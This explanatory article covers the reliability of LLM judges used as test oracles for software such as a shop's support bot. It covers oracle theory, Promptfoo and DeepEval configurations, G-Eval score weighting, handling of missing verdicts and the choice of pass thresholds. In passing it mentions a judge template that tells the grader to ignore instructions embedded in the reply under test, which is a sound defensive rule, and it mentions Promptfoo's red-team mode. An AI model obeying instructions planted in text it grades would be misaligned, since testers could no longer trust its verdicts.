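# Reliability of LLM Judges Used as Automated Test Oracles

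## What does it mean to use a language model as a test oracle?

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks whether the result is correct. The test oracle is the part of the test that does the checking. When the program contains a large language model (LLM), its output is often free text, and many teams now use a second LLM, called an LLM judge, as the oracle. They give the judge the output and some written criteria, and it returns a grade. How reliable its grades are depends partly on the model and partly on what the tester gives it.

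### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a systematic review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: an input, the system under test, the output, and the oracle. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false, which is correct because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The oracle needs a source for the right answer, which for leap years is the calendar. For most programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This is called the oracle problem.

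*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research up to 2012, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The survey compares every real oracle with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. A real oracle can err by accepting a bad output (a false pass) or rejecting a good one (a false fail). An oracle with no false passes is sound, and one with no false fails is complete. In general, no test oracle can be both. When no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person who judges the output. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful for making decisions but sometimes wrong.

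For text, the practical question is whether a quick, mechanical procedure exists for deciding if an output is correct (Ballı, 2026, *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*). Without one, Ballı at first missed that a length limit meant for one-token verdicts had also cut off a model's Turkish test answers after a few words. As a result, one judge seemed to pick the factual answer over the false one 32 percentage points less often in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and further checks made it look more solid. Reading the raw texts revealed the fault, which no statistic had exposed, and the gap disappeared once Ballı corrected the limit.

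### Why matching text fails

Suppose a shop's written policy lets customers return unused goods within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. A customer asks the shop's support bot, "How long do I have to return a jacket?" The tester has stored an expected answer: "You can return it within 30 days of delivery."

Suppose the bot replies, "You have thirty days from the day it arrives." An exact comparison fails this reply even though it is correct. If the tester searches for the string "30 days" instead, the reply still fails because the bot spelled out the number, while "We dropped the limit of 30 days, so you now have 60" passes. The tester can add "thirty" and "30-day" to the pattern and exclude "60", but the next wording will need another patch. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say (2026)* describes the same problem with a much shorter answer, "Federal Bureau of Investigation", for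 which "the FBI" and "F.B.I." are equally correct. Rule-based matching in that case rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how poorly exact matching agrees with human marking. Eight models answered reading-comprehension questions, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. Exact matching had an average correlation of only 0.22 with these human marks, compared with 0.40 for a score based on word overlap and 0.85 for the best of three LLM judges. None of one model's answers in the sample exactly matched the stored answers, often for reasons as small as writing "93.5%" where the stored answer was "93.5". The questions had short answers, usually a name or a number. Exact matching should do even worse on a support bot's answers, which are whole sentences.

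*CLEV (2025)*, a study of judging free-form answers, found that human raters nearly always agree with the matches that exact matching finds. The errors in exact matching are mostly correct answers marked as failures. A tester can therefore keep it as a first filter and send only the mismatches to a more flexible method.

### Writing the check or giving the verdict

A language model can supply that flexibility in two ways. It can write a check that ordinary code then runs, such as an assertion (a condition the output must meet) that the reply contains "30 days" or "thirty days". Or it can judge each reply itself, which makes the model the oracle. Mughal and Bilal found the first arrangement far more common. In 65 of the 83 studies they reviewed, the model generates an artifact that some other mechanism checks. In 16 it acts as the judge, and in two it validates an oracle from another source.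 Their review covers models used to test software and excludes studies in which a language model is the system under test, so it offers concepts for testing a support bot but no error rates.

A model that writes assertions from existing code tends to record what the code does, which may differ from what its developers intended. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests locked the fault in, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. That share would be even smaller in usual practice, because test generators normally discard any test that fails on the code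 they are given. The experiment assumes that developers accept every generated test without reading it, so careful review should reduce the damage.

In the shop's case, a model shown a bot that wrongly promises 60 days might write an assertion that requires "60 days". The test would be wrong, but a colleague could read it in the test file, and it would give the same result on the same reply every time. An LLM judge makes a new decision on each reply, so it may judge the same reply differently, and the tester can find a mistake only by checking the individual decision.

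### What the judge's verdict rests on

Mughal and Bilal's main point is that people confuse three questions about an oracle. The first is what form it takes, such as an assertion or a label. The second is its mechanism, or how the test arrives at pass or fail. The third is the source of its authority, or what a tester would point to if someone disputed the verdict. The term "LLM as a judge" describes a mechanism but doesn't specify the source of authority.

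Suppose the bot tells the customer that she has 14 days. If the judge's prompt includes the shop's policy, the judge can fail the reply and the tester can point to the sentence that gives the 30-day limit. Mughal and Bilal call such an oracle specification-derived. If the judge instead uses criteria that a support manager jotted down for this one test run, such as giving the 30-day limit and sounding friendly, the verdict rests on the manager's word and the oracle is human-elicited. The distinction depends on whether the description is durable and open to inspection, whoever wrote it, so a policy document counts as a specification and a rubric written for a single run counts as a person's criteria.

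Now suppose the prompt asks only, "Is this reply correct and helpful?" It contains nothing about this shop, so the judge has only what it learned in training, which Mughal and Bilal call model-parametric authority. Fourteen days is a plausible return window, so the judge may well pass the reply. If the manager objects, the tester can cite nothing to support the verdict.

On a dashboard these three tests look the same. Each one reports that an LLM judge passed or failed the reply.

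The taxonomy's four other sources are the current code and its existing tests, an earlier version of the program, a separate implementation, and basic signs of failure such as a crash. For example, the shop could use the bot's replies from last month as the reference. That would reveal a change in the bot's answer, but if the earlier answer was wrong, the test would treat it as correct.

Of the 22 studies in the review that use LLM judging at all, nine rely mainly on the model's own knowledge and eight on a specification. The weakest source in Mughal and Bilal's ranking is therefore slightly the most common in this small group. Their ranking is a conceptual one, based on how well a tester can defend a verdict, and they did not measure whether judges that use higher-ranked sources make fewer mistakes. A specification can also be wrong, and a competent judge given an outdated policy in its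 prompt will enforce the old rule.

### Grading one output or comparing two

LLM judging got its current name from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which had models grade chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, multi-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, though the study tested only models available in 2023.

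Much of the research since then uses pairwise judging, in which a judge chooses the better of two outputs. This suits ranking models. A pass/fail test usually has only one output to assess, so it relies on pointwise judging, in which the judge grades that output alone. In either format, the tester may also supply a reference answer, such as the shop's stored reply.

Findings about pointwise scoring do not carry over safely to pairwise comparison, or vice versa. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined how dependably a judge's results separate one system from another, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single judge, pointwise scores levelled off between 0.600 and 0.798 however many test items the evaluators added, while pairwise comparisons could reach 0.986. Pairwise comparison was less resistant to distraction, however, in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025).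 When they gave weaker answers irrelevant features that judges tend to like, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, against 9% for absolute scores. Neither study's results give the chance that a judge correctly passes or fails a single reply about returns.

### Naming the errors

Measuring a judge's reliability takes two numbers, because a judge can be good at catching bad outputs and poor at accepting good ones, or the reverse. A tester is looking for bad outputs, so sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge marks as failing. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. Suppose a support bot writes 200 replies, of which 40 are bad. If the judge marks 30 of the 40 as failing, its sensitivity is 75%, and the other ten are false passes. If it passes 152 of the 160 good replies, its specificity is 95%, and the other eight are false fails.

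*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* treats correct outputs as the positive class, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. A tester looking for bad replies would call this specificity.

Reliability and validity are broader terms from measurement theory. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. A judge is unreliable if it passes a reply on Monday and fails the same reply on Tuesday. It lacks validity if its verdicts, even when consistent, measure something other than what the tester wants to know.

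Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a reliable but invalid judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style, while others changed its scope or how strongly it was stated. With the judges set to comparable steadiness, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The paper calls the second figure "construct sensitivity", which is different from the share of bad outputs a judge fails. Overstated science is hard to detect, and a judge would presumably notice "30 days" changing to "60 days" more easily. It is less clear whether it would notice "you will get a refund" changing to "you should get a refund".

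Validity can also fail because the tester asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations (2026)* describes a system of several cooperating models in which the researchers wanted to count false assertions. But they asked the judge a question that covered any statement incompatible with the facts, including one model's report of another's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them the same way. The same problem could arise if the support bot replied, "You mentioned 60 days, but the limit is 30." A judge told to fail any reply containing a wrong return period might fail this one, and using a stronger judge would not fix the problem.

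### One run or many

So far each verdict has concerned a single reply, but a bot built on a language model may answer the same question differently next time. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes atomic oracles from aggregated ones. An atomic oracle judges one execution of the system. An aggregated oracle runs the system several times under the same conditions, applies an atomic oracle to each output, and combines the results by a rule.

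The rule for judging repeated runs should depend on how strict the requirement is. For a strict requirement, such as producing a required data format, Dobslaw and colleagues suggest passing the system only if no run violates it. For a softer one, such as politeness, a majority of runs may be enough. Stating the correct return period is a strict requirement, since every customer who is told "60 days" has a legitimate complaint.

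The choice of rule strongly affects the result. Suppose the bot gives the wrong period in one reply out of ten, and the atomic oracle makes no errors. A single-run test passes the bot 90% of the time. Over ten independent runs, the strict rule, which requires every run to pass, passes it only about 35% of the time, while a majority rule almost always passes it. But if the atomic oracle is an LLM judge with a specificity of 95% and independent errors, the strict rule would wrongly fail a faultless bot in about 40% of ten-run tests.

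Judging one saved reply ten times samples only the judge's behavior. Even if all ten verdicts agree, the bot may give the next customer a different answer. Sampling the behavior of the bot, which is the system under test, means running the bot itself ten times.

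## How does a judged test run, from output to pass or fail?

Each reply goes through the same steps, however many times a tester runs the bot. A test runner loads a question and sends it to the bot. It then puts the reply into a prompt for the judge and converts the judge's answer into a pass or a fail. Language models write the reply and the grade, and ordinary code does everything else. A wrong setting in that code can turn a low grade into a pass even when the judge made no mistake.

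### One test, step by step

The file below tests the shop's bot with Promptfoo, a command-line tool for testing prompts and models.

```yaml
prompts:
  - 'Answer the customer using this policy. {{policy}} Question: {{question}}'

providers:
  - openai:gpt-5-mini            # stands in for the support bot

defaultTest:
  options:
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol   # the judge

tests:
  - vars:
      question: How long do I have to return a jacket?
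      policy: Customers can return unused goods within 30 days of delivery.
    assert:
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: |
          Question: {{question}}
          Policy: {{policy}}
          Pass only if the reply gives the return period in the policy
          and adds no conditions that the policy lacks.
          Return pass=true or pass=false.
```

The entry under `tests` is the test case. Promptfoo inserts its question and policy into the prompt at the top and sends the completed prompt to the model under `providers`. Here a prompt and a small model stand in for the support bot. A team with a finished bot would connect the bot itself, so the test also covers its document search and any other code around the model.

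Suppose the bot replies, "You have 14 days to send the jacket back." With the `llm-rubric` line, Promptfoo has a model grade this reply, which requires a second prompt. Promptfoo's guide for testers, *LLM as a Judge*, includes a template for this prompt. The template has labels for the customer's question, the bot's reply and the rubric, plus instructions for the judge to answer in a fixed format and not to follow any instructions inside the reply.

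The judge receives only what the tester puts in this second prompt. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* lists two built-in variables for the prompt, the output and the rubric. The policy in the bot's own prompt does not reach the judge, so the file repeats `{{policy}}` in the rubric. If the tester leaves the policy out of the rubric, the test still returns a verdict, but it is based only on the judge's training.

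The judge then answers in JSON, a text format that code can read:

```json
{
  "reason": "The reply gives 14 days, but the policy gives 30.",
  "score": 0,
  "pass": false
}
```

Promptfoo reads the three fields, marks the test as passed or failed, and stores the result. Promptfoo's *Command line* explains that, by default, a run with even one failed test ends with exit code 100. A build server treats any nonzero exit code as a failure and can block the change to the bot. The judge's stated reason gives a developer a place to start investigating, but it may not accurately explain why the judge failed the reply.

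Some assertions are more specialized than `llm-rubric`. If the tester has a stored answer, `factuality` compares the reply with it and classifies the reply, for example as containing less than the stored answer or contradicting it. `context-faithfulness` checks whether the bot's retrieved documents support what it wrote. `select-best`, the pairwise option, picks a winner among several outputs and fails the others.

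### How "pass" and the score combine

The judge can return both a pass field and a score, and the two can disagree. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* states that if the tester has set no threshold, an explicit pass field decides the verdict and the score is only a statistic. If the judge omits the pass field in this case, any score above zero passes. If the tester has set a threshold, the score must reach it for the test to pass, and an explicit `"pass": false` still fails the test whatever the score.

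| Judge's reply | No threshold | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| `{"pass": true, "score": 1}` | pass | pass |
| `{"pass": true, "score": 0}` | pass | fail |
| `{"pass": false, "score": 1}` | fail | fail |
| `{"score": 0.3}` | pass | fail |
| `{"score": 0}` | fail | fail |
| neither field | grader error | grader error |

Some teams want the behavior in the second row, even though it looks like a bug. One sample prompt in Promptfoo's documentation tells the judge to count points and always pass the test, which suits a team that is only collecting scores.

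The case in the fourth row is more dangerous. Suppose the tester writes a rubric that awards partial credit between 0 and 1 and asks the judge for only a score. The bot gives the right return period but invents a restocking fee, and the judge gives it 0.3. If no threshold is set, the test still passes. Promptfoo lists this as a common misconfiguration and suggests either setting a threshold or having the judge return an explicit pass or fail.

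Averaging can hide a failure in a similar way. Promptfoo's `g-eval` assertion accepts a list of criteria. According to Promptfoo's *G-Eval*, it grades each criterion separately, averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold, 0.7 by default. Suppose a reply scores 1.0 for tone, 1.0 for clarity and 0.2 for the return period. The average is 0.73, so the reply passes even though it gets the return period wrong. Putting each criterion in its own assertion avoids this, because the test then fails if any assertion fails.

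### Which model is the judge?

If a test file doesn't name a judge, Promptfoo picks a default based on which companies' credentials it finds on the machine. A developer with an Anthropic key and a build server with an OpenAI key can therefore grade the same reply with different models. The default for a given company can also change. One page of the documentation names GPT-6 Sol as the built-in OpenAI grader, while another still lists GPT-5.

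A more serious problem comes from a single misplaced line:

```yaml
defaultTest:
  provider: openai:gpt-4.1   # answers the question and grades the answer
tests:
  - assert:
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: Gives the correct return period
```

The setting `defaultTest.provider` chooses the model under test for the whole file. If no judge is named elsewhere, Promptfoo also uses this model to grade the replies. The run still finishes normally, and the results look like any others. But the model may accept "14 days" for the same reason it wrote it, and some judges also favor text from their own model family.

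The usual fix is to name the judge under `defaultTest.options.provider`, which takes precedence. This fix doesn't work in Promptfoo's red-team mode, which attacks the system with hostile inputs, because that mode checks the two settings in the opposite order. Promptfoo therefore recommends listing the model under test in the top-level `providers` section, as the first file above does, and using `defaultTest.options.provider` only for the judge.

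### The same test in DeepEval

DeepEval, a Python library, runs judged tests inside pytest, a widely used test runner for Python code. This lets a team keep its judged tests next to its ordinary ones. The return-policy test might look like this:

```python
from deepeval import assert_test
from deepeval.metrics import GEval
from deepeval.test_case import LLMTestCase, SingleTurnParams
from shop import support_bot

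return_period = GEval(
    name="Return period",
    evaluation_steps=[
        "Find the return period in the actual output",
        "Give the lowest score if the expected output has another period",
        "Ignore differences in wording",
    ],
    evaluation_params=[SingleTurnParams.ACTUAL_OUTPUT,
                       SingleTurnParams.EXPECTED_OUTPUT],
    threshold=0.5,
)

def test_return_period():
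    question = "How long do I have to return a jacket?"
    case = LLMTestCase(
        input=question,
        actual_output=support_bot(question),
        expected_output="You can return it within 30 days of delivery.",
    )
    assert_test(test_case=case, metrics=[return_period])
```

The test function calls the bot, packs the reply with the stored answer, and passes both to `assert_test`. A DeepEval metric is a scoring procedure with a threshold. If any score falls below its threshold, `assert_test` raises an error and pytest marks the test as failed. DeepEval's *Unit Testing in CI/CD* contrasts this with `evaluate()`, which collects results without failing anything.

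DeepEval's metrics have no separate pass field, so the result depends only on the score. The default threshold for `GEval` is 0.5, while Promptfoo's version of the same method uses 0.7. With these defaults, a reply that scores 0.6 passes in DeepEval and fails in Promptfoo.

`assert_test` also accepts classifiers, for questions that need a label instead of a score. A tester could define one with the labels "answered", "refused" and "escalated", and set "answered" as the expected label for the jacket question. The test fails if the judge picks another label. If the tester doesn't set an expected label, the classifier can never fail the test.

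DeepEval also lets a tester mark a case as flaky, for replies that score so close to the threshold that they pass on some runs and fail on others. When a flaky case fails, DeepEval prints a warning and records the failure, but the build continues even if the failure is a real regression.

### G-Eval and the weighted score

The `GEval` metric takes its name and method from *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which grades summaries and dialogue without a reference text. The model first receives a task description and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and writes its own evaluation steps. It then receives the criterion, the steps and the text to be graded, and returns a score.

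They found two problems with the scores. One number, such as 3, often dominated, and the models wrote whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Their solution was to look behind the number that the model wrote. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before choosing each one it assigns a probability to every candidate. G-Eval multiplies each possible score s by its probability p(s) and adds up the results:

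score = Σ p(s) · s

For example, suppose the bot replies, "You have about a month." On a scale of 0 to 10, the judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 7. The weighted score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2, or 0.52 after dividing by 10, so the reply passes a threshold of 0.5. It would have failed if the test had used only the most likely score, which was 4, or 0.4. Such a split between 4 and 7 is arguably a reason for a person to read the reply.

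Weighting helped modestly in the original experiments. Liu and colleagues compared the judge's ranking of news summaries with the ranking from human ratings, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings match. With GPT-4 as the judge, weighting raised the average correlation from 0.502 to 0.514. The weaker GPT-3.5 gained more, from 0.346 to 0.401. These figures measure ranking, so they don't show how often weighting corrects a pass or fail.

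DeepEval keeps the step-writing stage but lets the tester skip it by supplying the steps. If the tester supplies only a criterion, the judge writes new steps on every run, which DeepEval's *G-Eval* gives as the usual reason scores vary. The file above supplies fixed steps to avoid this. The tester can also define score bands, such as 0–2 for "factually incorrect", or turn on a strict mode that allows only 0 or 1.

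### When the judge hides its probabilities

Many current models don't return token probabilities. According to the documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for connecting applications to models, GPT-6 and later models don't support them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that reasoning models in the GPT-5 series return when asked for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

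Tools respond to this in different ways:

- Opik, an evaluation library from the company Comet, requests the 20 most likely tokens and averages the scores among them. Comet's *G-Eval* warns that newer models may not expose these probabilities, so scores can change when a team switches judges.
- DeepEval applies the weighting automatically, but older documentation from its developer, Confident AI, makes an exception for custom judge models. With those, the score that the judge writes stands as it is.
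- Kiln, another evaluation tool, offers both methods. Kiln's *G-Eval* code can compute the weighted average or take the judge's plain score.
- Promptfoo's `g-eval` makes one call to write the steps and another to score the output, then scales the score to between 0 and 1.

Sampling can also estimate token probabilities that a judge doesn't expose. GPT-4 didn't expose them in 2023, when Liu and colleagues introduced the method, so they asked it for each score 20 times and used the frequencies as estimates. This takes 20 judge calls per grade. Some researchers instead keep using an older judge that does expose the probabilities. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still computes the weighted sum on a scale of 0 to 100, with GPT-4o as the judge.

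For a pass/fail test, the loss matters most near the threshold. A plain score on a ten-point scale can only be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, so the vague reply about a month, which passed with 0.52, would now get 0.4 and fail, even though neither the bot nor the rubric has changed. A team that switches judges should therefore recheck its threshold, even if the new judge is the better model.

### When there is no usable verdict

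Sometimes the judge returns nothing the code can use. The call may time out, the JSON may lack a closing bracket, or the score may be missing.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (Huang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The judges read 100 acceptance test scripts for a billing system and scored from 0 to 100 how fully each script covered its requirements. Senior test engineers had already scored the same scripts. The researchers tried 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort and ran each five times on every script. They counted an evaluation as complete if the first attempt returned valid output that their code could read.

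The share of first attempts that produced usable output ranged from 85.4% to 100% across configurations. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 with low reasoning effort reached 100%. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, had the lowest rate when run with high reasoning effort, failing on about 73 of 500 first attempts. Most failures came from malformed JSON or missing fields, and a few from timeouts.

A judge's completion rate is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-4o Mini came closest to the engineers' scores, with an average error of 6.07 points, but completed only 96.6% of its first attempts. GPT-4o completed all of its first attempts but had an average error of 8.34 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may follow a format more reliably, but any service can still time out.

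A missing verdict must not count as a pass, because nothing has judged the reply. If missing verdicts counted as passes, the whole suite would pass whenever the judge's service was down, even though no replies had been checked. Counting them as ordinary failures is safer, but it attributes the judge's problem to the bot. For example, if the judge passes 190 of 200 replies, fails 3 and returns nothing usable for 7, the pass rate is 95% with the 7 counted as failures and 98.5% with them counted as passes. The report should instead give 190 passes among 193 judged replies and list the other 7 as unjudged.

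Tools differ in how clearly they separate this third outcome from a pass or a fail. Promptfoo treats a reply with neither a verdict nor a valid score as a grader error and fails the test, even if the test is negated. For example, a `not-llm-rubric` test with the criterion "promises a refund after 30 days" passes when the judge finds no such promise. If a grader error counted as "criterion not met", the negation would turn it into a pass, so Promptfoo specifically prevents this.

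Letta, a platform for building agents, handles errors less carefully. According to Letta's *Rubric Graders*, when grading fails, the grader returns a score of 0.0 with an error message, so anyone who reads only the scores can't tell a broken judge from a terrible reply. DeepEval has a setting that ignores errors, which its *Flags and Configs* recommends for judges that often return invalid JSON and would otherwise halt the run. A team that uses this setting needs to count the ignored cases to know how many replies its results cover.

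When a judge fails to return a verdict, the simplest remedy is to ask it again. A judge that completes 96.6% of first attempts leaves about 7 of 200 replies unjudged, and if failures are independent, retrying each one once usually produces verdicts for all of them. But the input can also cause a failure. If a long reply makes the judge run out of space before it finishes its JSON, a retry with the same limit will probably fail again.

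Another remedy is to have the model's provider enforce the format. Promptfoo shows how to attach a schema that requires all three fields with the right types. A schema can conflict with weighted scoring, which needs token probabilities. The OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that both models returned these probabilities for free text but not when a schema was applied.

The code can also extract the wrong verdict from a readable reply. Some self-hosted judges return their reasoning along with the final answer. If the reasoning contains a draft such as `{"pass": true}`, the code may mistake it for the verdict. This error is harder to notice than a missing verdict because the report shows a normal pass. Promptfoo's `showThinking: false` setting removes the reasoning when the server returns it in a separate field.

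### Where the verdict goes

The checks that take the least computation should run before any judge does. Code can confirm, with the same result every time, that the bot's reply is not empty, stays under a length limit and has the required format. A reply that exactly matches a stored answer can skip the judge. Code could also check that every link in the shop bot's reply leads to the shop's own site.

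Promptfoo runs every assertion in a list, even if the first one fails, so putting the mechanical checks first doesn't save money by itself. To avoid paying for judge calls on malformed replies, a team has to run those checks as a separate evaluation beforehand. After those checks, Promptfoo suggests using a cheap judge for every reply and an expensive one for failures, borderline cases and high-risk topics.

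A team can then use the verdicts to block a change, to track the bot over time, or to choose what people should read.

A blocking gate runs whenever a developer proposes a change, and a failure stops the change. Each false fail interrupts someone's work, and a team that sees too many will start to ignore the gate. It makes sense to keep the gate small, with clear pass/fail criteria and only the most important questions, such as the return period. Promptfoo allows a minimum pass rate below 100%, but a run of 200 tests with a 95% minimum could pass with ten replies that give the wrong return period. Strict requirements need a separate run in which every test must pass. The build script should also check the exit code, since 100 means that tests failed or the pass rate was too low, while 1 means another error.

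A nightly run can be larger and slower because nobody is waiting for it. It can ask each question several times, cover rare topics and record graded scores for a trend chart. DeepEval's `evaluate()` suits nightly runs because it never fails a build. Promptfoo reuses stored model responses by default, so a nightly run on an unchanged file may repeat an old reply and an old grade. In that case, a steady line on the chart would not be evidence of stable performance. The `--no-cache` option forces new responses.

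An offline review queue uses the judge to decide which replies people read. A false fail wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time but doesn't stop a release. A false pass is worse because the reply never enters the queue, so reviewers should also read a random sample of passes. Replies with no usable verdict should also go in the queue. Close calls are harder to identify. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* suggests sending a case to a person when the model's two most likely answers have nearly equal probabilities, but this works only with models that still expose those probabilities.

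The queue can also supply the gate with new tests. DeepEval describes a paid service that sends failed conversations from the live application to engineers or subject experts, whose reviewed cases become tests. If a customer asks about returning a gift and the bot answers incorrectly, a reviewer can write down the right answer, and the next proposed change to the bot will have to pass that test too.

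## Where should the pass mark be set?

A team can also use the replies that reviewers label to help choose its threshold. If it doesn't choose one, it gets the tool's default, which in Promptfoo is 0.5 for some metrics and 0.7 for `g-eval`. The default is the same whichever model does the grading, so the team has to compare the judge's scores with human labels to find out how often that judge passes bad replies or fails good ones.

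### The cost of each threshold

Suppose people at the shop label 100 of the bot's replies, 80 as good and 20 as bad. The judge then scores every reply from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 40% | 97.5% |
| 0.7 | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 48 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 95% | 60% |

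With a pass mark of 0.7, for example, the judge fails 15 of the 20 bad replies, a sensitivity of 75%, but also fails 10 good ones. Raising the pass mark to 0.9 reduces false passes from 5 to 1 but increases false fails from 10 to 32.

A pass mark of 0.5 gives the most correct verdicts, with 86, compared with 85 at 0.7 and 67 at 0.9. But at 0.5 the judge passes more than half of the bad replies. Counting correct verdicts treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a false pass is worse for the shop because it can send a customer the wrong return period, while a false fail takes up some of a developer's time.

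The team can put this into numbers by counting each false fail as 1 and each false pass as some multiple of that:

cost = false passes × cost of a false pass + false fails

| Threshold | False pass costs 5 | False pass costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 × 5 + 2 = 62 | 12 × 10 + 2 = 122 |
| 0.7 | 5 × 5 + 10 = **35** | 5 × 10 + 10 = 60 |
| 0.9 | 1 × 5 + 32 = 37 | 1 × 10 + 32 = **42** |

If a false pass is five times as bad as a false fail, a pass mark of 0.7 does the least harm overall. If it is ten times as bad, 0.9 does the least. Raising the mark from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents four false passes but adds 22 false fails, so it reduces the total harm if a false pass is more than 5.5 times as bad. To choose between the two marks, the team only needs to judge whether a false pass is that much worse.

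The best threshold also depends on how common bad replies are. Labelled sets often contain a larger share of failures than real use does, because people add the failures they know about. If only 5% of the bot's real replies are bad and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 1,000 replies would cost about 324 at a threshold of 0.5, 244 at 0.7 and 405 at 0.9, even with a false pass costing 10. The best threshold is then 0.7 again, because there are fewer bad replies to catch and many more good ones to fail by mistake.

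### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same trade-off at every threshold. Its vertical axis is sensitivity, and its horizontal axis is the share of good replies that the judge fails, or 100% minus specificity. For the shop's judge, a threshold of 0.5 gives a point at 2.5% across and 40% up, 0.7 gives one at 12.5% and 75%, and 0.9 gives one at 40% and 95%. The curve starts at the bottom left, where every reply passes, and ends at the top right, where every reply fails. The curve for a judge that scored at random would follow the diagonal between those corners.

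The area under the curve summarizes how well the scores separate good replies from bad ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good reply scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Joining the shop's points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Two judges may have very different curves, and Chen and colleagues point out that comparing them at their default thresholds compares one arbitrary point on each. The better judge can look worse because its default threshold is badly set.

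A large area doesn't help a team place the threshold, though, because the area depends only on the order of the scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade answers to difficult math and science questions. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, had an area of 0.875. Yet when the researchers changed its scale from 0–5 to the deliberately odd 0.74–1.48 and converted both sets of scores to 0–100, 88% of its scores moved by more than 10 points. GPT-5.4 had an area of 0.934, and 12.7% of its scores moved that far.

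### Scores bunch on a few values

LLM judges tend to use only a few of the available scores, so their ROC curves are not smooth and testers have few distinct thresholds to choose from. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. It gave each of 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent legal analyses. Pass marks of 4, 5, 6 and 7 would produce the same verdicts on those essays, and a pass mark of 8 would fail all of them.

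Scores are often concentrated at the top of the scale. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations on a 0–5 scale. Many of those answers were no doubt correct, but a tester who thought the judge too lenient could not set a pass mark above 5. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on MT-Bench, and the average score was 9.58 out of 10. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used pairs of answers in which one was already marked as better. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better answer a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, largely because of ties.

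Judges differ in where their scores bunch. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen judges put most solutions to research-level math problems near 10, while GPT-OSS judges spread the same solutions across the scale. The essay scores in *MAGIC* (2025) clustered near the middle. A team therefore has to plot its own judge's scores to correct for bunching, rather than assume that every judge is generous.

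Judges also favor round numbers. When Kim and colleagues asked for scores from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini chose 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Switching between more ordinary scales, from 0–5 to 0–1, shifted 28.1% of the scores for instruction following by more than 10 points out of 100, but only 4.8% of those for open-ended chat questions.

Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer greatly reduced such shifts where answers were clearly right or wrong. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, their share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% for math problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for chat questions, probably because "excellent" is more open to interpretation. The rubric for the return-period test can define the top score exactly.

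### The same score from a different judge

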